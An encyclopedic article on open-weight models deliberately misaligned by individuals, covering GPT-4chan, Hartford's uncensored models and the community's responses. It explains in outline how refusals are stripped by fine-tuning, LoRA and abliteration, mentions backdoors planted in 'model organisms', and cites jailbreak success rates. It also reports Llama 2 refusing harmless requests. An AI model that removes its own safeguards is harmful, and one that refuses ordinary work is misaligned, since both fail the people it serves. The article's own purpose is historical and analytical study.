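# Deliberately misaligned AI models released by individuals, and how communities responded

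## What open models are, and what it means to misalign one on purpose

A deliberately misaligned AI model is one that its maker has trained or edited to give harmful, false or unrestricted output. Individuals and small groups have published such models since 2022. Some write hate speech in the style of an internet forum, some answer almost any request, and some produce fake nude pictures of real people. Researchers have built a few to show that it can be done. In most cases, a company or research group trained a model at great expense and put it online, then someone with far less money changed it and published the new version. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original models of just one type, those altered to stop refusing harmful requests. At least 1,055 makers were active on a single website between January 2024 and March 2026.

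### One model, from its developer to a laptop

A language model is a neural network defined by a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between the network's small processing units, and together the weights determine what text the model produces from a given input. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Users of a closed model can only send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor what they do and cut off their access.

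Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral AI, is an open-weight model with about 24 billion weights. The first step in making such a model is pretraining, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Mistral's mid-sized model presumably cost much less, but almost no one working alone could pretrain a model of even that size. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to decline requests.

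The developer then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Part of this process, called safety training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The developer shows it examples of good refusals, or scores its answers and rewards the ones that people prefer. The refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. Commercial products often add filters outside the model that screen requests and answers, but a person who runs downloaded weights at home can leave those off.

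Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, to make a version of Mistral's model that refused very little. "Uncensored" is the builders' own term for a model whose refusals someone has removed on purpose. According to 10a Labs, the method combined fine-tuning with abliteration, the hobbyists' name for editing a model's weights directly. By Venice's own measure, the resulting model refuses 2.2 percent of the time.

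Work of this kind is cheap because it starts from finished weights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) cites a case in which less than $200 of training on one graphics card cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to roughly one percent. That model is almost three times the size of Mistral's. The training used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights sit in large tables, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a table W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then runs on W + BA. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers, while a B of 5,000 by 10 and an A of 10 by 5,000 hold 100,000 in total. Together, B and A form an adapter, a small file that people can share separately and add to the original weights.

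The Dolphin version of Mistral's model was uploaded to Hugging Face, the main hub where people publish and download models. A model's page there usually includes a model card, in which the uploader describes what the model is, how its maker built it, what it is for and what is wrong with it. The card can warn people about the model but cannot stop them from downloading it. Gating can limit downloads to some extent by requiring people to identify themselves or accept conditions first. According to the online magazine The Gradient (2022), Hugging Face rushed out the gating feature in June 2022 in response to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a hateful message board.

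The remaining obstacle is size. At two bytes per weight, 24 billion weights fill about 48 gigabytes, more than most personal computers can hold in memory. A quantised copy rounds each weight to a coarser value that needs only half a byte. It loses some accuracy but takes up only about 12 gigabytes, which a good laptop can run. Volunteers routinely make these copies, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged versions of the Venice model on Hugging Face. Someone who downloads one can run it offline, and Mistral, Venice and Hugging Face cannot see what that person does with it.

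*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight models and the rules around them, starts from the facts that no one can recall released weights and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same two facts as the reason misuse of open-weight models concerns every country at once.

### Three things a maker can do to a model

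The simplest way to misalign a model is to train it on harmful content. Researchers did this well before any hobbyist became famous for it. In 2019 a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist). OpenAI reported in November that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. Even from an innocent opening line, a model like this will probably continue in the style of the text it was trained on.

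Removing refusals, as was done to Mistral's model, is a different operation. The model keeps roughly the same knowledge but answers questions it used to refuse. The person modifying it does not need to add any hateful or dangerous material.

A maker can also plant a single falsehood in a model that is otherwise accurate, or a hidden behavior that appears only when a request contains a particular phrase. Safety researchers plant such traits to study them, and they call the resulting model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

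The distinction matters to anyone policing a model hub, because some of these models are harder to spot than others. People can recognize a model trained on hate from a few lines of its output, and an uncensored model often has "uncensored" in its name because that attracts users. A model with a planted falsehood passes for the original, and its maker has every reason to describe it as the original.

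### The quarrel over the word

Many builders would deny that they have misaligned anything. They call safety training censorship because it lets a company, usually one foreign to the user, decide what an adult may ask of software running on their own computer. Venice uses the same language when it publishes a "censorship refusal rate" for its Dolphin model. Yannic Kilcher, the YouTuber and AI researcher who made GPT-4chan, objected on other grounds. When the safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner wrote that someone had "explicitly designed" the model to produce harmful content, Kilcher, as its designer, disputed the description in an exchange that The Gradient preserved.

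The builders have a fair point about refusals. In alignment research, misalignment usually means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. An uncensored model does what its user asks more reliably than the original did, and removing refusals does not add a wish to hurt anyone. The Combating Terrorism Center article usefully distinguishes what a model is capable of from what it is willing to provide, and removing refusals changes the second. A person still has to make the request, and people do so for many reasons. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around uncensored models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

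But a tool without aims of its own is enough for someone planning an attack. The Combating Terrorism Center article reports a test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Only 57 percent of all responses were full refusals, so ordinary safety training is already unreliable, but the two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The article also warns that stripped models can perform worse and behave quite differently from the originals, so a builder who says that only the refusals changed may be wrong. The complaint about censorship does not apply to the other two practices, training a model on racist posts and planting a lie in it, because the builder has chosen the content.

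"Deliberately misaligned" is best read, then, as a description of what the maker did. It implies nothing about motives inside the model.

### Release norms before June 2022

The closest thing to a rule about publishing risky models was a precedent OpenAI set in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed concerns about misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. The company released only a much smaller version, withheld the training data and code, and called the decision an experiment. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

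By May the experiment was called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions with time to study each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the schedule: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the first.

Several companies went along with OpenAI's release schedule. Hugging Face said that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli firm, thought the danger was exaggerated but followed the schedule. Nvidia trained a much larger model and kept the weights private, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad press. These details come from Toby Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with many of the people involved. They suggest that the companies held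 back mainly out of courtesy and concern for their reputations.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full GPT-2 on cloud computing that Google supplied free, worth about $43,000 by his estimate. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he promised to publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, talked to him about disinformation, but Leahy was still inclined to release it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on the safety of very advanced AI, persuaded him not to, arguing that this model would do little damage but that a habit of caution would matter a great deal once more powerful systems arrived. The copy turned out to be poor, so less was at stake than people had assumed. Leahy's *Addendum* gives its score on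 a standard test of predicting text as 43.79, against 18.67 for GPT-2, where lower is better.

In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a model of the same size as the full GPT-2 and close to it in performance. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, many other people could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. They put the cost at about $50,000 of computing, also donated by Google. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The release does not seem to have hurt them. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) celebrated the text collection they had assembled for the project, by then the most downloaded dataset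 on Hugging Face, and called its publication a "small act of rebellion".

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model out of malicious hands for perhaps four to seven months. When OpenAI published the full model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or there may have been little to fear, and the available evidence doesn't settle which. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that with the smaller model already public, motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI withheld.

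The next proposal tried to replace one company's judgement with a procedure. Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had suggested that a neutral board decide who should get early access to a model. On 17 May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) published a more detailed version of the idea in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. They objected that each developer of foundation models, large models that others adapt to many tasks, set its own release policy. They proposed that a developer announce which models were available for study and that researchers apply with a plan for managing the risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess each application, and the board would make a recommendation, but the developer would make the final decision. Norms would develop from these cases over time.

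Neither arrangement covered a person working alone, partly because both were voluntary. Staged release also depended on everyone who could copy the model agreeing to wait. A company has a reputation to protect, but Shevlane points out that universities have little power to stop their members from publishing. A restriction can even give a student a reason to release a model, since Leahy said that putting something off limits made it more enticing. He was also unusually easy to reach, because he announced his plan weeks ahead and asked for objections. The Brown students never told OpenAI's policy team that they meant to release.

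The Stanford board would have controlled access to models that developers still held, so someone fine-tuning a model already on the internet would not have needed its approval. Liang and colleagues also limited their proposal to research access and excluded public deployment, so the board would not have reviewed a bot released on a forum either.

Money was the one practical barrier in 2019. Both student projects needed computing worth tens of thousands of dollars, which Google could have refused to provide. Fine-tuning a published model needs only a small fraction of that computing. By the spring of 2022, the research collective EleutherAI had put a capable language model, GPT-J, online for anyone to download. Kilcher used it to build GPT-4chan, which he released on 3 June, seventeen days after the Stanford proposal appeared.

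## GPT-4chan: a model trained on a hateful forum, 2022

Kilcher, who is Swiss, is best known for YouTube videos that explain new AI papers. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* traces the project to Elon Musk's claim that Twitter had far more bots than the official 5 percent. Kilcher decided to build his own bots and picked a forum that allows almost any post.

The forum was /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous site 4chan, where racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories are common. In 2020, academics published a dataset of about 3.3 million threads and 134.5 million posts from the board, covering three and a half years between 2016 and 2019, for other researchers to study. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on this dataset. "The model was good in a terrible sense," he said in the video announcing it.

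### The bots on /pol/

Kilcher first connected the model to a single bot, which looked to other users like one person in the Seychelles who posted very often. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) describes how users started threads to work out who the stranger was. Some suspected a government agent or a whole team, and when others suggested a bot, sceptics replied that it did not respond like one. A run of blank posts revealed that it was a bot. People on /pol/ often post a picture with no words, and the model had learned to leave the text blank but could not attach a picture.

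Kilcher then adjusted the software and sent in more bots. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine of them posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours. Kilcher said this was more than 10 percent of all posts on the board that day, which is plausible, since the 2020 collection averages roughly 105,000 posts a day. Mellor counts ten bots and about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods. None of the bots disclosed that it was a bot. After Kilcher withdrew them, users kept accusing one another of being bots.

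On 3 June 2022 he posted the video, called "This is the worst AI ever", and released the model's weights on Hugging Face, the code for running it on a server, a set of test results, and a website where anyone could try it. He kept back the code for the bots but offered the logs of their conversations to researchers who asked. On the model card for ykilcher's *gpt-4chan*, he wrote that the model would very likely produce racism, sexism, homophobia and antisemitism. He strongly advised against deploying it in the real world without a good understanding of its behavior and strict limits on where and for how long it ran, although he had already run it on a live forum for a limited time.

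His audience mostly enjoyed it. He also announced the project as ykilcher on Reddit's machine learning forum, in a post titled *This is the worst AI ever*. One of the most popular replies came from a user who had typed "hi" to the model and got back a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans. Another user got a cheerful paragraph about the meaning of life, and someone pointed out that much of the original GPT-J remained in the model.

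### Hugging Face, 3 to 20 June

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before uploading the model, when the company was still working on a way to restrict downloads. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face later wrote, in a message that The Gradient preserved, that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait. The model went up on Friday 3 June with no restrictions and with a widget that let visitors try it on the page. Within hours, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, publicly alerted Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the company.

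On Monday 6 June, Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, continued the argument on the model's page, opening a discussion titled *Decision to Post* under the username KCramer. She could see why someone would train a model on 4chan and test it, but not why Kilcher would let it make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Oakden-Rayner agreed with her and asked Hugging Face to restrict access. Kilcher replied that the site was only storage space for the model and the wrong place for a debate about the bots.

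Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that the company would probably have discouraged it if Kilcher had asked. This is consistent with Tunstall's account if Kilcher had asked about publishing the model but not about running the bots. After what Delangue described as a lot of internal debate, the company had decided to leave the model up, provided that the card and the video clearly warned about its problems and the widget was removed. He thought that researchers could learn something from a model trained on such data and mentioned its results on a test of truthfulness.

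Delangue was largely improvising. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) points out that Hugging Face had no content policy for a case like this and no department to handle one. The company published a content policy in August 2022. Several people in the discussion thought the compromise was inadequate. The widget produced one reply at a time, but a person who downloaded the weights could produce thousands, and more than a thousand people had already downloaded them. They argued that if the company was going to gate access, it should take the model down until the gate was ready.

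By Delangue's account, engineers in Paris started on the gate as soon as they woke up on Tuesday 7 June, and a rushed first version went live that day. Delangue told Vice that the company had gone further and blocked all downloads. On 20 June Hugging Face made the block indefinite. A gate cannot control how people use a model once they have the weights. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the company had looked for a licence or a gate that would guarantee that people used the model only for research, and had not found one.

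By then The Gradient had counted more than 1,400 downloads, and several people had posted copies elsewhere and were sharing the links on Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's own chat server. One user wrote in the Hugging Face discussion that he had copied the whole model to other public sites. GPT-4chan was therefore still available after 7 June, though a little harder to find.

### People who did not know they were in an experiment

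Oakden-Rayner objected to both the bots and the download. She wrote on Twitter about the bots, "This experiment would never pass a human research #ethics board." Medicine has strict rules on consent because doctors and scientists have a history of hurting people without it, usually people with little power. Kilcher had exposed strangers, many of them probably teenagers, to tens of thousands of hateful messages without asking or telling them, on a board where radicalisation was a known risk.

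Kilcher answered that he was not acting as an academic. "I'm a YouTuber and this is a prank and light-hearted trolling," he told Vice. He argued that users of /pol/ expect bots and foul language, and that his bots were milder than the regulars. He invited doubters to spend some time on the board and decide whether more posts like these would change anything.

The defence is reasonable as far as the language goes, since anyone who opens /pol/ has chosen to read this kind of thing. But those users had not agreed to take part in a test, and by Kilcher's own account they kept suspecting each other after the bots had gone. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, worried that thousands of extra posts in the same vein made a view look more widely shared than it was, and thought it possible that they had pushed somebody over the edge. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it would be hard to show,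 because the users were anonymous and nobody was measuring their opinions.

The claim that the project was only a prank is weaker. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account, read through the project's public chat channel and found that the work had taken about three months. One early aim was a paper treating the bots as a kind of Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human, but Kilcher later dropped it. In the text messages that Kurenkov read, nobody discussed ethics or possible harm.

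Oakden-Rayner may have had too much faith in ethics boards, since one has approved an experiment with undisclosed bots. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) covers a study in which researchers posted AI-written messages in a Reddit debating forum without its members' consent. The university stood by its approval, although it gave the lead investigator a warning. A board might well have objected to Kilcher's version, though, because his bots posted in a hate forum rather than one meant for civil debate.

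Vee (2022) observes in *Automated Trolling* that Kilcher worked outside any institution, so the ethical reviews that govern university research did not apply to him.

### A ready-made tool for hate speech

The second complaint was about releasing the weights. Oakden-Rayner did not object to making the model, but she proposed sharing it the way hospitals share patient data. Applicants for that data register, describe their research and sign an agreement, and in one case they must first pass a course in research ethics.

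Kilcher asked her for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words did not. He added that he had not released the bot code, that most websites require a login, and that even 4chan had eventually blocked him. He also said that the model was hard to control and tended to "misbehave in odd ways", which would make it a poor tool for a campaign against a particular person or group.

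Kilcher's best argument was that his release made little difference, because anyone could already download GPT-J and the 4chan posts, and a capable programmer could have made the same model without him. Kurenkov replied that most people are not capable programmers with experience of training language models. Kilcher had explained the approach, trained the model and supplied code for running it, so a would-be abuser only had to write the bot. Kilcher partly conceded the point, writing that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero", but he doubted that it was significant here.

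His comparison with GPT-J also leaves out how each model behaves by default. Cramer fed GPT-4chan four harmless tweets. It answered one with a single racial slur and another, about the climate, with a conspiracy theory about the Rothschilds. She guessed from this that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four tries are weak evidence for that estimate, but they do show how little effort it took to get toxic output. Cramer also argued that OpenAI, which controlled access to the better-known GPT-3, would have banned Kilcher for trying this, so he used GPT-J, which nobody could take away from him.

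Others objected to the demand for proof. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, compared Kilcher to someone who throws a fortune in petrol-station cards over a prison wall, and argued that nobody needs to wait for the first fire before calling that stupid. Arthur Holland Michel, who writes on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more worried about volume, since a coordinated team could make far more posts than the 30,000 one man had made in a few days. In Kilcher's defence, a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that publishing a model only tells people how to do some mathematics, and that whoever uses it to hurt someone is responsible for the harm.

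More than four years on, there is little sign that people used GPT-4chan for anything worse than the original stunt. *Incident 259* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the platform's users as the injured party. Its two reports are both news stories from June 2022 about Kilcher's own bots. This is weak evidence of safety, because hateful posts aren't labelled with the model that wrote them. Still, the critics' forecast of automated harassment remains unconfirmed in this case, and the known harm came from Kilcher's bots rather than from the downloadable model.

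### Was it "more truthful"?

Kilcher's claim to have contributed to research rested largely on one test, TruthfulQA. He announced in the video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". Lin, Hilton and Evans built the test, described in *TruthfulQA* (2021), to measure how often language models repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote its 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, so that some people would get them wrong because of a common misconception.

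A typical question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A popular belief is that it causes arthritis, but nothing in particular happens. The misconception appears many times on the web, so a model trained on web pages tends to repeat it. People answered 94 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 58 percent for the best model that Lin and colleagues tested. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the web's misconceptions more thoroughly.

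In the multiple-choice version, one of two ways to score a model, each question has four or five possible answers, only one of them true. The model earns a point if it assigns the true answer a higher probability than the others as a continuation of the question. Random guessing would earn 22.6 percent, and GPT-4chan got 22.5 percent, a difference of less than one question out of 817.

GPT-3 and GPT-J scored lower still. The wrong answers are popular myths, so a model that has learned those myths will do worse than random guessing. Anything that disrupts this learning, such as months of forum abuse, will push the score up towards chance. Kurenkov suggested that training GPT-J on random strings of characters would improve its score even more. A model that had learned the correct answers would score well above chance, and one that Anthropic had recently built reached 31 percent.

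In the other version, the model writes its own short answer, and a human judge, or a model trained to imitate one, decides whether it is truthful. GPT-4chan did better than the models it was compared with here too. But Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it contains no false statement, so a model can score points by answering "I don't know" or by making a true remark about something else. The automatic judge may also have been less accurate on replies in the style of /pol/, which look nothing like the answers it was trained on.

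Kilcher first presented the result as a discovery about 4chan. When people pressed him, he said he had meant to expose the benchmark's flaws. Kurenkov could find no place where he had presented the result that way, but Mellor reports that he did acknowledge the test's shortcomings, and Vee considers the criticism a legitimate contribution to AI research. The criticism is fair, because a score that rises when a model gets worse at answering questions isn't measuring what most people mean by truthfulness. But much of it was already in print. Lin and colleagues had reported nine months earlier that bigger models did worse and had explained why, so Kilcher's result was an amusing demonstration of a known problem.

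He also did not need to publish the weights to make the point. He told Vice that he wanted others to be able to reproduce his results, which is a good scientific reason for sharing a model. But he could have sent the weights to researchers who wrote to him, as he offered to do with the bots' logs.

### The statement of 21 June

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, had co-written the proposal of 17 May for a board to review access to powerful models. Five weeks later, he and Stanford political scientist Rob Reich published a short statement called "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". They conceded that the AI community still lacked norms for releasing models, but argued that its members should condemn clearly irresponsible behavior. By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

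Liang and Reich's statement condemned Kilcher specifically for using the model "to generate and deceptively post" more than 30,000 messages without saying that a bot had written them. He posted them on a board that the statement linked to white-supremacist violence, such as the mass shooting in Buffalo that May. Liang and Reich said that this decision did "not meet any test of reasonableness" and that his actions deserved censure. People often misdescribe the statement. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that the signatories condemned the creation of the model, and Vee reports that the statement censured its release.

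The statement explicitly left room for training a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect and understand it. Liang repeated on Twitter that there were "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" to do so. This probably made the statement easier to sign for people whose own work depended on such material. Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, two of the researchers who had collected the /pol/ posts, both signed it. The statement set no rule on whether Kilcher should have put the weights online, the question Hugging Face had spent two weeks trying to answer.

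Some people disliked seeing hundreds of professionals condemn one man. Even before the statement, one of Kilcher's defenders on Twitter had hoped that "safety people" would not bully independent researchers into silence. Vee objected to singling out the last person in a chain. Anonymous posters wrote the hateful text, academics collected it, EleutherAI and others supplied the means of imitating it, and Hugging Face hosted the result. One answer is that only Kilcher decided to run the bots, which were what Liang and Reich condemned. Vee's argument has more force against people who wanted to censure Kilcher for the model.

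Vee also doubts that there is much of an "AI community". She describes a few hundred people with good jobs writing to thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who could download the same tools and had never agreed to anyone's guidelines. The signatories could damage Kilcher's reputation among researchers, which he may have cared about, but he had a large audience that liked the video. Kurenkov, who signed, expected Kilcher's fans to dismiss the criticism as an attempt to cancel him.

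After criticising Kilcher in their exchange, Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic and other hateful messages, and posted a selection of them on 9 June to show what could happen to people who spoke out. Kilcher condemned the abuse. It was harsher and more personal than anything in the statement, and it came from strangers whom no professional body could discipline either.

### What 4chan text turned out to be good for

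Kilcher had said his model would be useful to science. In 2022 the closest comparisons were projects such as ToxiGen, whose makers used a language model to generate hateful sentences for training better filters. They explained why they thought the benefits outweighed the risks and asked people to fill in a form before downloading the data. Three years later, a group at Harvard tested a more surprising use for the same posts Kilcher had used.

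Developers usually strip abusive text out of the data on which they pretrain a model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether this makes the finished model harder to clean up. Their reasoning starts from how a network stores ideas. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

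E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here each v is an arrow of length one. The overlap is 0 if two arrows are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. With N concepts in M dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more. For the 12 concepts and 4 dimensions of the group's toy network, that minimum is 0.43. When one concept was rare in the toy network's training data, it was badly entangled with others, and it became less so as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text can't easily suppress toxicity without damaging something else.

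They then tried this on Olmo-1B, a real but small language model with about a billion weights. They pretrained copies of it on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus a varying amount of 4chan. The 4chan share went from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, and they trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance. Simple classifiers using the network's internal activity were, on average, only about a point better at recognising toxic sentences with the 25 percent model than with the clean one. But the 25 percent model had more parts whose activity was especially useful for recognising them, and those are the parts one would want to adjust.

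The researchers made the adjustment with a technique called steering, in which a program shifts the activity of 30 selected components away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The user can choose the strength of the shift. The table gives the results for the clean model and the one with 10 percent 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

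| Treatment | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instructions | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model trained without it. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model, with almost no loss of quality. Strong steering nearly eliminated the toxicity but noticeably worsened the model's predictions. The pattern also held for a common form of safety training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. This training reduced toxicity to 27.45 in the model with 10 percent 4chan text, but only to 38.86 in the model without any. The 4chan text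 barely helped ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, where toxicity was 37.62 with it and 39.27 without. Steering worked best with about 10 percent 4chan text, and the benefit shrank above that share. Li and colleagues warn that the right share for other models would have to be found by experiment, and that 25 percent was a deliberate exaggeration.

They also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each with extra text that a program had optimised to break the model's defences. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80 percent of the time on both models. Strong steering cut this to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the other.

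This supports one part of Kilcher's defence, that there are good reasons to train a model on 4chan, but Liang and Reich had already granted that. It is much weaker support for GPT-4chan itself. Li and colleagues mixed a small amount of 4chan text into a larger body of ordinary text from the start of training, then worked to suppress what the model had learned from it. Kilcher took a finished model, trained it further on nothing but /pol/, and left it that way. The first row of the table is closest to his model, and there the 4chan text only made matters worse. The Harvard group also didn't need his weights or his bots, because the posts had been public since 2020.

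## Eric Hartford's uncensored chat models, 2023 onward

In May 2023, eleven months after Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a software engineer named Eric Hartford put several chat models called WizardLM-Uncensored on Hugging Face. Kilcher had trained his model on millions of forum posts, many of them hateful. Hartford instead took an existing set of about 70,000 training examples, deleted those in which a chatbot refused or moralised, and trained on the rest.

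Thompson's New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (2023) reports that Microsoft had laid Hartford off the year before. ChatGPT dazzled him, but he grew frustrated when it refused to answer some of his questions on ethical grounds.

### Where the refusals came from

Most hobbyist chat models of that spring started from a base model such as Meta's LLaMA, which had not been trained to refuse questions. To teach it to answer them, the makers sent thousands of questions to ChatGPT and used the replies as training examples. ChatGPT declined some of the questions, and those refusals went into the training set too. The new model learned from them when to refuse and how to word the refusal. Hartford's *Uncensored Models* compares this to a big brother teaching a little brother.

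Hartford gives an example from the WizardLM data. The user is playing a spy who has to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. It is a word puzzle, but the recorded answer is a refusal to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". A model trained on enough such answers will refuse other harmless games.

Hartford adapted a script that others had used to uncensor a similar model, Vicuna. The script searched WizardLM's training examples for refusals and for answers he considered biased, and removed them. He then repeated WizardLM's original training on the remaining examples, which took about a day on a rented machine for the smallest version. Because he started from the base model and had removed most of the refusals from the examples, he had no earlier refusal training to undo. This method, refusal-filtered fine-tuning, requires a suitable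 set of examples, which the later method of abliteration does not.

WizardLM-Uncensored still refused some requests. When Thompson's newspaper tested it, the model would not explain how to build a bomb, but it suggested several ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar prompts. Hartford later wrote on the card for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b* that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs", so no model built on it is truly uncensored. He presumably meant attitudes the base model had learned from its pretraining text. His filter may also have missed some refusals.

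### "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model"

In his essay, Hartford uses "alignment" to mean a chatbot's refusals and the opinions that come with them. He calls OpenAI's version "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and he thinks popular public chatbots should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. But he gives four reasons why other models should exist too.

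He also asked GPT-4 to rebut the essay, then to answer its own rebuttal, and he published both. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford explained that GPT-4 was more likely to be civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery". He found merit on both sides but judged his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct". GPT-4 argued each side because Hartford asked it to, so the exchange can't show who was right, but some of the objections are good.

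Hartford's first reason is cultural. He thinks ChatGPT's answers follow American popular culture and law and lean politically liberal, and that every model trained on those answers inherits the slant. He wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims to have their own models. He says there is no single correct alignment, and that even if there were, it would not have to be OpenAI's.

One company's choices were clearly spreading into other people's models. GPT-4 generated the objection that hate groups are also interest groups. This was already a practical concern. In June 2023, GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, published an analysis of far-right chatbots, including a discussion of LLaMA's leak on 4chan. GPT-4 also generated a counter-rebuttal, which suggested leaving such groups to law enforcement. That works for crimes the police can detect,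 but much extremist propaganda is legal in the United States, and nobody can monitor a model on a private laptop.

A reader commented under the essay that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how Hartford would identify a biased answer and whether he would just be adding a bias of his own. Hartford does not answer this in the essay. ChatGPT had also written the examples he kept, so the finished model had learned from OpenAI's answers, minus those Hartford disliked. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* reports how two of his models responded when a reporter asked why some races have lower IQs than others. The smallest WizardLM-Uncensored answered that there was "some evidence" for such claims, while Dolphin, a later model, called them myths. Removing refusals evidently did not make the models neutral, since they contradicted each other.

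### Villains, erotica and spicy mayonnaise

Hartford's second reason is that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist writing something like *Game of Thrones* needs characters who torture and murder. Erotic roleplay is legal, whatever other people think of it. Someone may simply be curious about how a bomb works, and he points out that neither the curiosity nor the knowledge is illegal.

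Hartford had plenty of evidence that safety training was clumsy. *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally*, a page from Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, compares Meta's Llama 2 with an uncensored version. When asked who made Rose promise never to let go in the film *Titanic*, Llama 2 declined to answer and recommended respecting people's privacy. It also refused to write a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo". Mark Gimein's sympathetic article about uncensored models in The Atlantic brought the complaint to people who would never download one.

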